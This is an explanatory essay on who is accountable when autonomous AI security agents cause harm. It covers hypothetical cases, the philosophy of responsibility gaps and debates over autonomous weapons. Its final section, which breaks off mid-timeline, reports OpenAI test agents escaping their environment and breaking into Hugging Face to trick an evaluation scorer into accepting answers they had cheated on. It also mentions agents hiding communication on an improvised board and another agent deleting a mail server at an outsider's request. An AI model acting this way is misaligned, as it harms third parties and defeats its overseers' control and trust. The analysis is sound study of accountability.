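# Who is accountable when an autonomous AI security agent acts without human oversight

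## What a responsibility gap is and how security agents can create one

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The term dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias applied it to machines that learn in *The responsibility gap*. In a hypothetical case, a retailer sets an AI agent to test the retailer's own network for weaknesses overnight. The agent finds a stored password, tries it on every machine it can reach, and gets into a server owned by a bookkeeping firm that runs payroll for the retailer and thirty other businesses. It changes a setting to widen its access, the server fails, and the firm cannot pay anyone's wages for two days. No human approved the login. The engineer who started the test had gone home and had only asked the agent to find out how an intruder could reach the customer records.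 The company that trained the underlying model had never heard of the bookkeeping firm.

The owner of that firm will want to know whose fault this was, and everyone she asks can reply that they neither did it nor saw it coming. There is a responsibility gap if all those replies are good excuses, but there may be no gap if even one of them is a bad excuse from someone who wants to escape blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades over which is more usual with autonomous machines. They got real cases to consider in 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked real organisations in a wrongly configured test.

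### What security agents do

A security agent is an AI system that acts by itself to attack, test, defend or police, rather than only advising. It usually combines a large language model with software that can run commands. The agent receives a goal, tries an action, reads the result and picks the next step, and it can repeat this for hours. A testing agent looks for ways into a network so that the owner can close them. A defending agent watches traffic and may disconnect a machine or lock an account. Other agents sort reports for the police, and an autonomous weapon may choose whom to shoot at. Robert Sparrow based a much-discussed 2007 argument on such weapons.

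On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provided clearer evidence of how far such agents can get alone. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in twelve runs out of twelve, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

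Conditions favoured the attackers because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were on duty, and a router error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show what a public model would do against a staffed security team. It matters more for questions of responsibility that, as Zorz reports, the agents were given only an objective. The people who set the task had not planted a route for the agents to find, so they could not have listed the steps in advance. Agents' capabilities are also changing quickly. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, and anyone who formed a view in spring of what a security agent might do had good reason to revise it by winter.

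### Who stands behind the agent, and where

An agent usually involves three parties. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and sets its general behaviour. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and decides what it may access. The operator is whoever gives the agent its task and has the job of monitoring it. In the payroll case, these are the model company, the retailer and the engineer, though the retailer could have hired an outside testing firm as operator instead. One organisation can also hold two roles. In the Zero Energy test, OpenAI was the developer, and AISI was both deployer and operator.

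The company that sells a testing tool often builds it on another company's model, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) finds that such supply chains obscure who is accountable. The paper also draws an analogy to principal-agent law, under which someone who delegates authority stays responsible for the delegate's foreseeable actions. By that analogy, the deployer or operator would be responsible only if the agent's actions were foreseeable, which Matthias denies. Outsiders can also steer an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge.

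What any of these people can do depends on their place in the agent's cycle of acting and reading the result. A human in the loop approves each act before it happens. A human on the loop can only watch and interrupt, and a human out of the loop does neither. The engineer who went home was out of the loop. If she had stayed to watch, she would have been on the loop by job description, but a person in that role can be close to out of the loop in practice because the agent processes too much text to follow. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in the AISI test used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about five months to get through that much text, though a good part of it is probably the model's own earlier work, processed again.

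Matthias anticipated this problem. He argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than its operator, or one that works too fast or handles too many variables for a human to follow. In a note about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, he adds an economic reason, that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could check every one. The retailer likewise bought an agent so that no engineer would have to stay up all night. Blaming the engineer because she is the nearest human would make her what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains the term as the person nearest the system absorbing blame for failures of a wider arrangement of people and technology.

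### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Most accounts of responsibility set two conditions. The control condition requires that the person could have changed what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what could happen. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, an article on medical AI, counts whatever a person could reasonably be expected to know as part of the knowledge condition, so ignorance that the person could easily have avoided is no excuse.

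*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. If she had instead skipped every inspection for three years, few people would excuse her, even though she would have no more control than the careful driver at the moment the wheel came off. Basing her responsibility on an earlier choice that she did control is called tracing, and it is the natural reply to anyone who says that nobody controlled what a machine did at the moment it did it.

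### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the two conditions clearly divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer lists what a device will do in its operating manual, and this transfers control of the device to the operator. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way is responsible if it burns down their house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because the (unwritten) manual for candles does not cover explosions.

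Once a machine learns during use, its manual no longer reliably describes how it will behave. One of the article's examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a business meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer can answer that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. The mistake was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to learn.

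Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is fairly to blame for what a machine does only if that person meets the control condition and the knowledge condition.
2. In a learning machine, control over behaviour moves from the maker to the machine's own training and to the environment in which it works.
3. The maker therefore cannot predict the machine's particular acts or check it for every error beforehand.
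4. The operator cannot make up for this by supervising, because the machine has better information or works too fast.
5. Someone who cannot predict or control a particular act fails the conditions in premise 1, even if they know how often acts of that kind occur.
6. So it is unfair to blame the maker or the operator for the act.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work. Society therefore has to address the gap through morality and law.

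Premise 2 needs some adjusting before it fits a security agent. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while they work. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment, so the lift manufacturer's excuse doesn't apply in quite the same form. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which applies Matthias to AI agents, lists several other sources of unpredictability: the standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, and whatever emerges from tools, other agents and the surroundings. It concludes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. That is surely true, but complete control is a high bar that car drivers don't meet either.

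Critics attack premise 5. Matthias defends it in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems too quick, because people blame drunk drivers for risking harm even though the drivers cannot predict which pedestrian they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone. On similar grounds, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either the harm is blameless or blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. Matthias comes close to conceding this in another footnote, where he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls that "a different point", but the critics consider it the main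 one.

Whether this objection defeats a given excuse depends on what people knew about the risk, and Matthias's argument is harder to defend for security agents than for lifts. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through the software or suppliers that the target relies on. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. A retailer that deploys an agent after these reports can hardly claim that nobody imagined it might get into a supplier's server.

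That still leaves the deployer who knew the risk, took every reasonable precaution, and had bad luck. Some philosophers accept this remaining gap. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges also collapse now and then through nobody's fault, and that society accepts this if the builders have made failure as rare as the technology allows and have kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), who discuss this view at length in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, answer that it comes close to assuming what is in question. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI. That doubt seems fair for an agent that finds routes nobody planted.

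### Four gaps instead of one

The owner of the bookkeeping firm might want more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is a set of four connected problems with different causes.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap Matthias described the culpability gap. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong, and the gap opens when AI makes prediction and control so much harder that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The payroll failure is an example if all the excuses hold. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before learning machines existed, through the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed a part. In the payroll case, somebody at the retailer left a password in a file, somebody at the bookkeeping firm allowed the same password on two systems, and somebody else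 chose the testing tool. None of these lapses looks as serious as what followed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to get compensation.

A moral accountability gap arises when someone cannot explain an action to a person who is owed an explanation. People at least sometimes owe one another reasons for what they do, even when they have done nothing wrong. This is close to what other writers call answerability. Suppose a defending agent locks an employee out of her account. She asks the security analyst why, and he can tell her only that the system rated her behaviour as risky. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing, but he cannot explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the similar example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that came from an AI system.

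A public accountability gap arises when someone in public office owes an explanation but doesn't give one. For example, a police force might buy an agent to decide which burglary reports get a visit from an officer. If a councillor asks why one district gets so few visits, the chief constable might not know, and the supplier might treat how the agent works as a trade secret. The gap also arises because automation moves discretion from officials who met the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work no elected body routinely examines.

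An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. This gap can exist before anything has gone wrong. For example, a product manager at a company that makes testing agents may believe that the job is to find as many weaknesses as possible, and may never have thought about who owns the servers beyond the customer's. A colleague who has thought about it may be unable to get the extra week needed to build in a limit before launch. This is perhaps the easiest of the four gaps to overlook, because there is not yet a victim to complain.

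### The dispute over the definition

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to the longer list because using one label for four problems invites confusion, since a solution to one may not solve another. For example, a law that requires explainable AI might satisfy the councillor, but it would not give the bookkeeper the redress she thinks somebody owes her.

Da Silva reserves the term "responsibility gap" for cases where, under leading theories, we can attribute less responsibility to any person or group than someone should bear according to robust intuitions. One of Da Silva's cases, taken from Philip Pettit, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. A storm that wrecks a house leaves no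 such gap, because on reflection nobody thinks a person must be responsible for the storm.

A responsibility gap can therefore exist even when some people are partly to blame. The engineer, the retailer and the developer might each deserve a little blame for the lost payroll, and the total could still fall short of what the harm seems to call for. People often react to such cases this way. The weakness of this account is that it relies on intuition. Someone who thinks our reactions to machines are mistaken will want to correct those reactions, and will see no gap to fill.

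Johannes Himmelreich's test, which Da Silva also reports, relies less on how strongly people feel. Under this test, there is a gap when something with only minimal agency performs an act, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A human tester who tried a client's password on a stranger's server and crashed it would plainly be responsible, and the AI agent is at least a minimal agent. The remaining question is whether anyone is responsible for what the agent did, which returns to the dispute over premise 5.

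Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control does not lie where it should. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, had earlier described a similar "control gap", which exists when an agent's actual causal control over events does not match the control that morality requires of it. The payroll case would involve an epistemic gap if no log showed who had left the route to the supplier open. It would involve a control misalignment because a program could alter a stranger's server while nobody was in a position to stop it.

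This proposal is practical because the two problems suggest remedies, namely better records and tighter limits on what an agent can access. Its drawback is that it has no special name for the case that troubled Matthias, in which all the facts are known, control was sensibly arranged, and still nobody is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would simply call that a blameless harm. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether that answer is enough for the person harmed.

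Another criticism concerns the two conditions themselves. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call them a red herring because evidence from cognitive science shows that people also often fail to know what they are doing or to control it competently. If so, opaque machines are less novel than Matthias supposed. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. But both arguments are about what is new, and people still apply the conditions in practice. Someone who has lost two days' business because of somebody else's agent will still ask who knew and who could have stopped it.

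### Four questions to put to a case

Whichever definition one prefers, a verdict on a particular harm needs answers to the same four questions:

- Who could have stopped it?
- Who knew, or should have known, that it could happen?
- Who answered to those harmed?
- Who bore the cost?

In the payroll case, the retailer could have stopped the agent by blocking connections to any machine outside its own network. The engineer could have stopped it only by staying at her desk, and even that might not have worked. The developer could not have intervened that night, but it could have trained the model to check who owns a server before logging in. The retailer should have known that its network connected to a supplier's server, and the developer should have known how often its model strays from a task. The engineer may have known neither. The retailer's excuse therefore looks the weakest.

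The other two questions can have different answers. The retailer can explain to the bookkeeper what happened without admitting fault, and until someone does, nobody has answered to her. Her firm and its clients bear the cost unless the law shifts it to someone else. It can do so by imposing liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In some areas of law, liability is strict, which means she would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

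## The autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

Money could put right most of the harm in the payroll case, whoever paid, but not the harm in the best-known argument about responsibility gaps in security work. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. He finds no fair answer and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

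In the thought experiment, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, made it clear that they want to surrender, and pose no threat. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the weapon knew what it was doing and had reasons for it. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten the troops who were watching, or been avenging other robots. None of these reasons would justify the killing, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a war crimes charge.

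If a sensor had failed, investigators could look for whoever built or maintained it, but the only thing that went wrong here was the weapon's choice. Sparrow grants that cruise missiles and other weapons that only guide themselves to a target raise no new ethical question. His argument is about machines that act on something like beliefs and desires and revise them through experience.

### Programmer, commander, machine

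The programmers are an obvious choice to blame, since presumably nobody wanted the weapon to do this, and Sparrow agrees that blaming them would be fair if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever sends it out anyway takes on the responsibility. The weapon may also have changed through learning since delivery, like Matthias's lift, so blaming the programmers would eventually be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

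Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells will miss, accepts that risk, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. In his view, autonomous weapons are different because they choose their targets. Unpredictability can't be the difference, since armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right target more reliably than shells do. The officer's orders influence the weapon's choice but don't determine it, and beyond some degree of autonomy it becomes unfair to punish the officer for that choice.

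The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding them. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or scrap it, and people might find this satisfying. But it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people. If they later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever pass this test. A machine that did would be a moral person whose death mattered as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in a soldier's place.

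### Why a gap would make the weapon wrong to use

None of this yet shows that using the weapon is wrong, because society accepts the occasional bridge collapse that is nobody's fault. Sparrow therefore needs another premise, that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths of the enemies killed in it. He takes this premise from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible and how armies may fight it.

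Sparrow gives two reasons for this. First, killing enemy soldiers when nobody will answer for their deaths is disrespectful. It treats them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who was responsible or why. Second, in practice, courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals, and armies that need not fear prosecution will probably behave worse. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no individual responsible. He includes anti-personnel mines among these because nobody decides which person they will kill.

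If the weapon's power to choose means that the officer is not responsible for the prisoners' deaths, the same holds for every target the weapon picks, including the lawful ones. Suppose an officer sends the weapon to destroy tanks, and it finds and destroys some. By this reasoning, nobody is responsible for the deaths of the crews either. Few people would accept that, and the officer had no more control over the choice of tanks than over the choice to bomb the prisoners. Sparrow could reply that the officer at least wanted the tanks destroyed, but then responsibility depends on what the officer wanted as well as what the officer controlled.

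An army might try to avoid the problem by having a person approve every attack. Sparrow thinks this would work for a while, but he expects armies to give it up. Combat may become too fast for human decisions, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and once one country drops the requirement, others will have a strong incentive to follow. The person who approves the attack may also depend on an AI to identify the target. If a pilot's display wrongly marks a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot still makes the final decision, but it is based mostly on what the display shows.

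### Child soldiers

Sparrow's general principle, that nobody else is responsible for what an agent does autonomously, is too strong as it stands. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer chose freely to commit it. A defender could reply that the person who hired the killer intended the death, whereas the officer never asked for the prisoners to die. A closer parallel would be an officer whose human soldiers murder prisoners against orders. We may blame that officer somewhat for poor supervision, but the soldiers bear most of the blame. When a machine takes the soldiers' place, nobody bears their share, which is the kind of shortfall Da Silva's definition describes.

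Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. This has little to do with reliability, since, as Sparrow points out, sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height. He expects the same problem with autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future, because they will be too independent for us to blame their commanders but not enough like people for us to blame the weapons themselves.

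Critics use the same example to argue the opposite. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point to the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony wanted unjust killings, so the example is an easy one. But Simpson and Müller think the point holds without any such intention, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

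Simpson and Müller accept that nearly autonomous agents can leave a gap in responsibility in other circumstances. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that nobody was fully responsible for the death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But nobody had trained those boys, armed them and sent them out to use force, as an army does with a weapon.

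This seems right for a weapon that the army knew, or should have known, might decide to kill prisoners. The best reply on Sparrow's behalf is that the charge of negligence assumes the weapon was unfit for the job. If years of tests had shown it to be better than human soldiers at respecting a surrender, sending it out would look careful, and the learner driver would no longer be a good comparison.

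### How much risk is tolerable

Simpson and Müller separately consider machines that pursue only the goals people have set for them. Such a machine can still kill civilians by malfunctioning. They call the reliability a system must achieve its tolerance level. Public officials would have to set this level for weapons and license only the models that meet it, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use each weapon only in the conditions it was made for. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part and the weapon still attacks, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody may be to blame. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company might to the few patients whom a worthwhile medicine harms.

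But civilians in the country under attack never agreed to this risk, and putting it on them so that the other side's soldiers can stay at home may seem unfair. Simpson and Müller answer this objection by extending an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
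|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Under G, nobody's risk rises, though some people gain more than others. H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons cannot offer anything like it, because they take one side's soldiers off the battlefield and leave the other side's civilians on it. Using them is like G only if they put those civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Engineers dispute whether any weapon will meet the first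 condition.

The argument is persuasive about malfunctions, but the weapon in the surrender case did not malfunction. Simpson and Müller themselves suggest that the argument applies to machines that cannot choose their own ends, and this weapon killed the prisoners for ends of its own. Sparrow can also say that a low death rate doesn't give a widow anyone to hold responsible for her husband's death. Simpson and Müller respond that ideas of respect depend partly on convention. People got used to artillery and self-checkout tills, and in time they may not find it disrespectful to leave a killing to a machine. The comparison with artillery is fair, though the one with tills is poor.

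In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow later argued more directly from respect, claiming that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a critical response with the same main title, argues that autonomous weapons don't really differ from accepted weapons in this way. A soldier killed by long-range shelling probably gets no more respect from the gun crew than from a drone.

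### What the commander controls

The officer's excuse was that the weapon made the choice. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and asks what the officer controls. Under his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise.

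Suppose an officer orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. The weapon bombs a target. In a similar situation it might have picked a different one, or none, so the officer did not control that bombing. But the officer did control whether the weapon was out on patrol, where it might bomb something. Himmelreich argues that control over this risk meets the control requirement for holding the officer responsible. He compares the officer to a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would consider that an excuse.

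The comparison is imperfect because starting that machine can only result in murder, whereas most results of the patrol may be lawful. In another of Himmelreich's examples, which fits better, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the service may have done nothing wrong and so not be culpable, but is still answerable to the families, and has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise.

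Himmelreich also thinks the officer will usually meet the knowledge condition. Anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes attack the wrong people, and an army that tests its weapons can tell its commanders how often. He adds that this applies whether the weapon misidentifies the soldiers or, as in Sparrow's case, detects that they have surrendered and bombs them anyway.

Himmelreich's broader outcome includes the possibility that nothing gets bombed, so controlling it amounts to little more than controlling whether the weapon is deployed. Sparrow never denied that the officer controls that. Sparrow could reply that the relatives want someone to answer for these deaths, and that the officer can only answer for having taken a risk. Himmelreich concedes part of this. He leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy, and how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the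 risk the commander took.

Even so, the exchange weakens Sparrow's argument. He agreed that an officer is responsible for stray shells, so he has to explain why a weapon that chooses its targets is different from one that is merely unpredictable. He says only that its ability to attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". Until someone explains the difference, an officer who risked using the weapon has no better excuse than one who risked using artillery.

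The officer who launches the weapon is rarely the only person who made a decision. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command solves the problem, since a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels. In the surrender case, a general might have approved that type of weapon, a planning staff might have chosen the area, and an officer might have decided to launch it that day. Tracing these decisions is a sensible way to find out who did what. Sparrow's best reply is the problem of many hands. If the general, the planners and the officer each took a small and reasonable risk, each has at most a small share of responsibility, and nothing guarantees that these shares add up to responsibility for a massacre.

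### The wish to punish someone

People who see a massacre are not usually satisfied when responsibility is divided into small shares. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that robots will increasingly cause harm for which people want someone punished, although nobody deserves to be. He writes about everyday robots and sets military cases aside, but his argument fits the surrender case well.

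Danaher argues that when a robot hurts someone, people will look for a culprit. They readily see intention behind events, they punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to base punishment more on what the offender deserves than on whether it will deter others. But on the view of punishment that Danaher adopts, a person deserves it only for harm that they intended or caused through recklessness or gross negligence. The robot cannot meet that standard because it lacks the necessary mental capacities. Its makers often won't meet it either, because they did not expect what the robot did, and each member of a large team may bear only a small share of any fault. The retribution gap is the difference between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves.

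Danaher accepts that someone who believes in deserved punishment could see no problem here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But he worries about what people will do when they want someone punished and the courts cannot do it. They may lose trust in the courts or find a scapegoat. One of his examples is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general who commanded troops in the Philippines during the Second World War. The Allies executed him for crimes his troops had committed, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Sparrow fears that armies would treat the officer in Sparrow's own example the same way.

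People might also blame the machine. Danaher describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer could exploit this by designing robots that attract the blame. Danaher's argument is partly a prediction, because most of the evidence about retribution comes from people judging other people. The public might learn to see some robot accidents as bad luck. He also suggests that reformers who oppose retribution might find an audience once there is often nobody to punish.

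### States and armies as responsible agents

All three of Sparrow's candidates are individuals. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that some organisations are also moral agents, which can have duties and deserve blame. An organisation qualifies if it has an identity beyond that of its members, can make decisions that differ from what some or all of them want, can reflect on its reasons, can carry out its decisions, lasts over time and sees itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions, but a loose coalition formed for a single war does not, so blame for what it does has to fall on its members.

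Today's AI systems don't qualify either. Erskine regards them as tools of the people and states that use them. Only an organised group can wage war, so blaming individuals alone leaves out part of the act. Individuals can still be blamed, and commanders have extra duties to ensure their subordinates follow the rules of war. In the surrender case, the state chose to buy a weapon that could select its own targets and decided how much testing was enough. It can also investigate, apologise, compensate the families and withdraw the weapon.

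This argument counts against the claim that only something that can suffer can be responsible. Erskine says that organisations are not moral patients, meaning that nobody owes them moral concern for their own sake. If a state can be responsible without being able to suffer, a machine's inability to suffer doesn't show that it cannot be responsible. Erskine instead excludes machines because they cannot yet reflect, as moral agency requires, on their reasons for acting.

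Sparrow could answer that he wanted an individual to be held responsible, and the public might agree with him. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines on banks and wanted bankers punished. So the state can answer for the killings and pay compensation, but this may not satisfy the wish for retribution.

Erskine is more worried that people will wrongly treat the machine as the responsible party. One example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find, track and shoot a target without help. As a safeguard, its makers require an operator to type a password and then give a manual command before it fires. An operator who accepts every target the turret selects may come to feel that she is following its instructions, but Erskine insists that the decision is still the operator's.

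### What governments have said

Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles that are not legally binding. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and armies should operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command. The principles do not specify which person is accountable. A group of government experts then had until the treaty's 2026 review conference to draft elements of a further agreement. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block a text.

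The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. An Army regulation from 2014, which Himmelreich quotes, made commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do.

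These two standards could lead to different verdicts on the surrender case. Under the Army's wording, the officer is responsible however careful they were. If the standard is only appropriate care, a careful officer has an excuse, and the next question is who judged the weapon fit for use. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. That seems largely true of answerability, since a government can decide by regulation who must explain a killing, but it can't make someone deserve blame by regulation. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility voluntarily, but accepting responsibility is also different from being at fault.

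### From weapons to software agents

Much of this applies to the agent that broke into the bookkeeping firm's server. The retailer did not choose that server, but it did choose to run an agent that might reach one like it, and on Himmelreich's account it has to answer for taking that risk. As with the learner drivers, a company that gives an agent passwords and network access without checking whether it stays within its task is negligent in the ordinary sense. Simpson and Müller's first condition, adapted to this case, would give strangers a complaint if the agent damages their systems more often than a competent human tester would, however much the retailer saves. Danaher's warning about scapegoats applies to the engineer who went home.

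The chain of command is harder to apply to security agents. A general can give orders to everyone below, and a military court can trace responsibility up and down the ranks. The retailer, the firm that sold the testing tool and the company that trained the model have no common superior. They are linked only by contracts, and the bookkeeper is not a party to any of them.

Sparrow's conclusion that nobody should use the machine rests on what an army owes to the people it kills. Nobody thinks that a business may run software only if some individual can be blamed for every failure. Compensation can also do far more for the bookkeeper than for the soldiers' families, and Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to close through strict liability or insurance funds. But if a security agent cut off a hospital's systems and a patient died, money would not be enough, and Sparrow's question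 about who answers for the death would apply again.

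## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when agents running on two of them got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator, roles that are split among three parties in the payroll case. It had trained the models, decided what the test machines could reach, set the tasks and employed the people whose job was to watch. It was also a customer of Hugging Face, so unlike the developer in the payroll case, it could not claim that it had never heard of the victim.

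According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI asked them to do this. The test, called ExploitGym, sets a model 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, and some of the tasks may have no solution. At OpenAI's request, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports their finding that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's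 own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer.

### The warnings and the decisions

On 26 August, OpenAI published the technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The following sequence of events comes from both.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
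| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they had found |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the tests |
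| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an unknown AI agent | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Investigators connected their own agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

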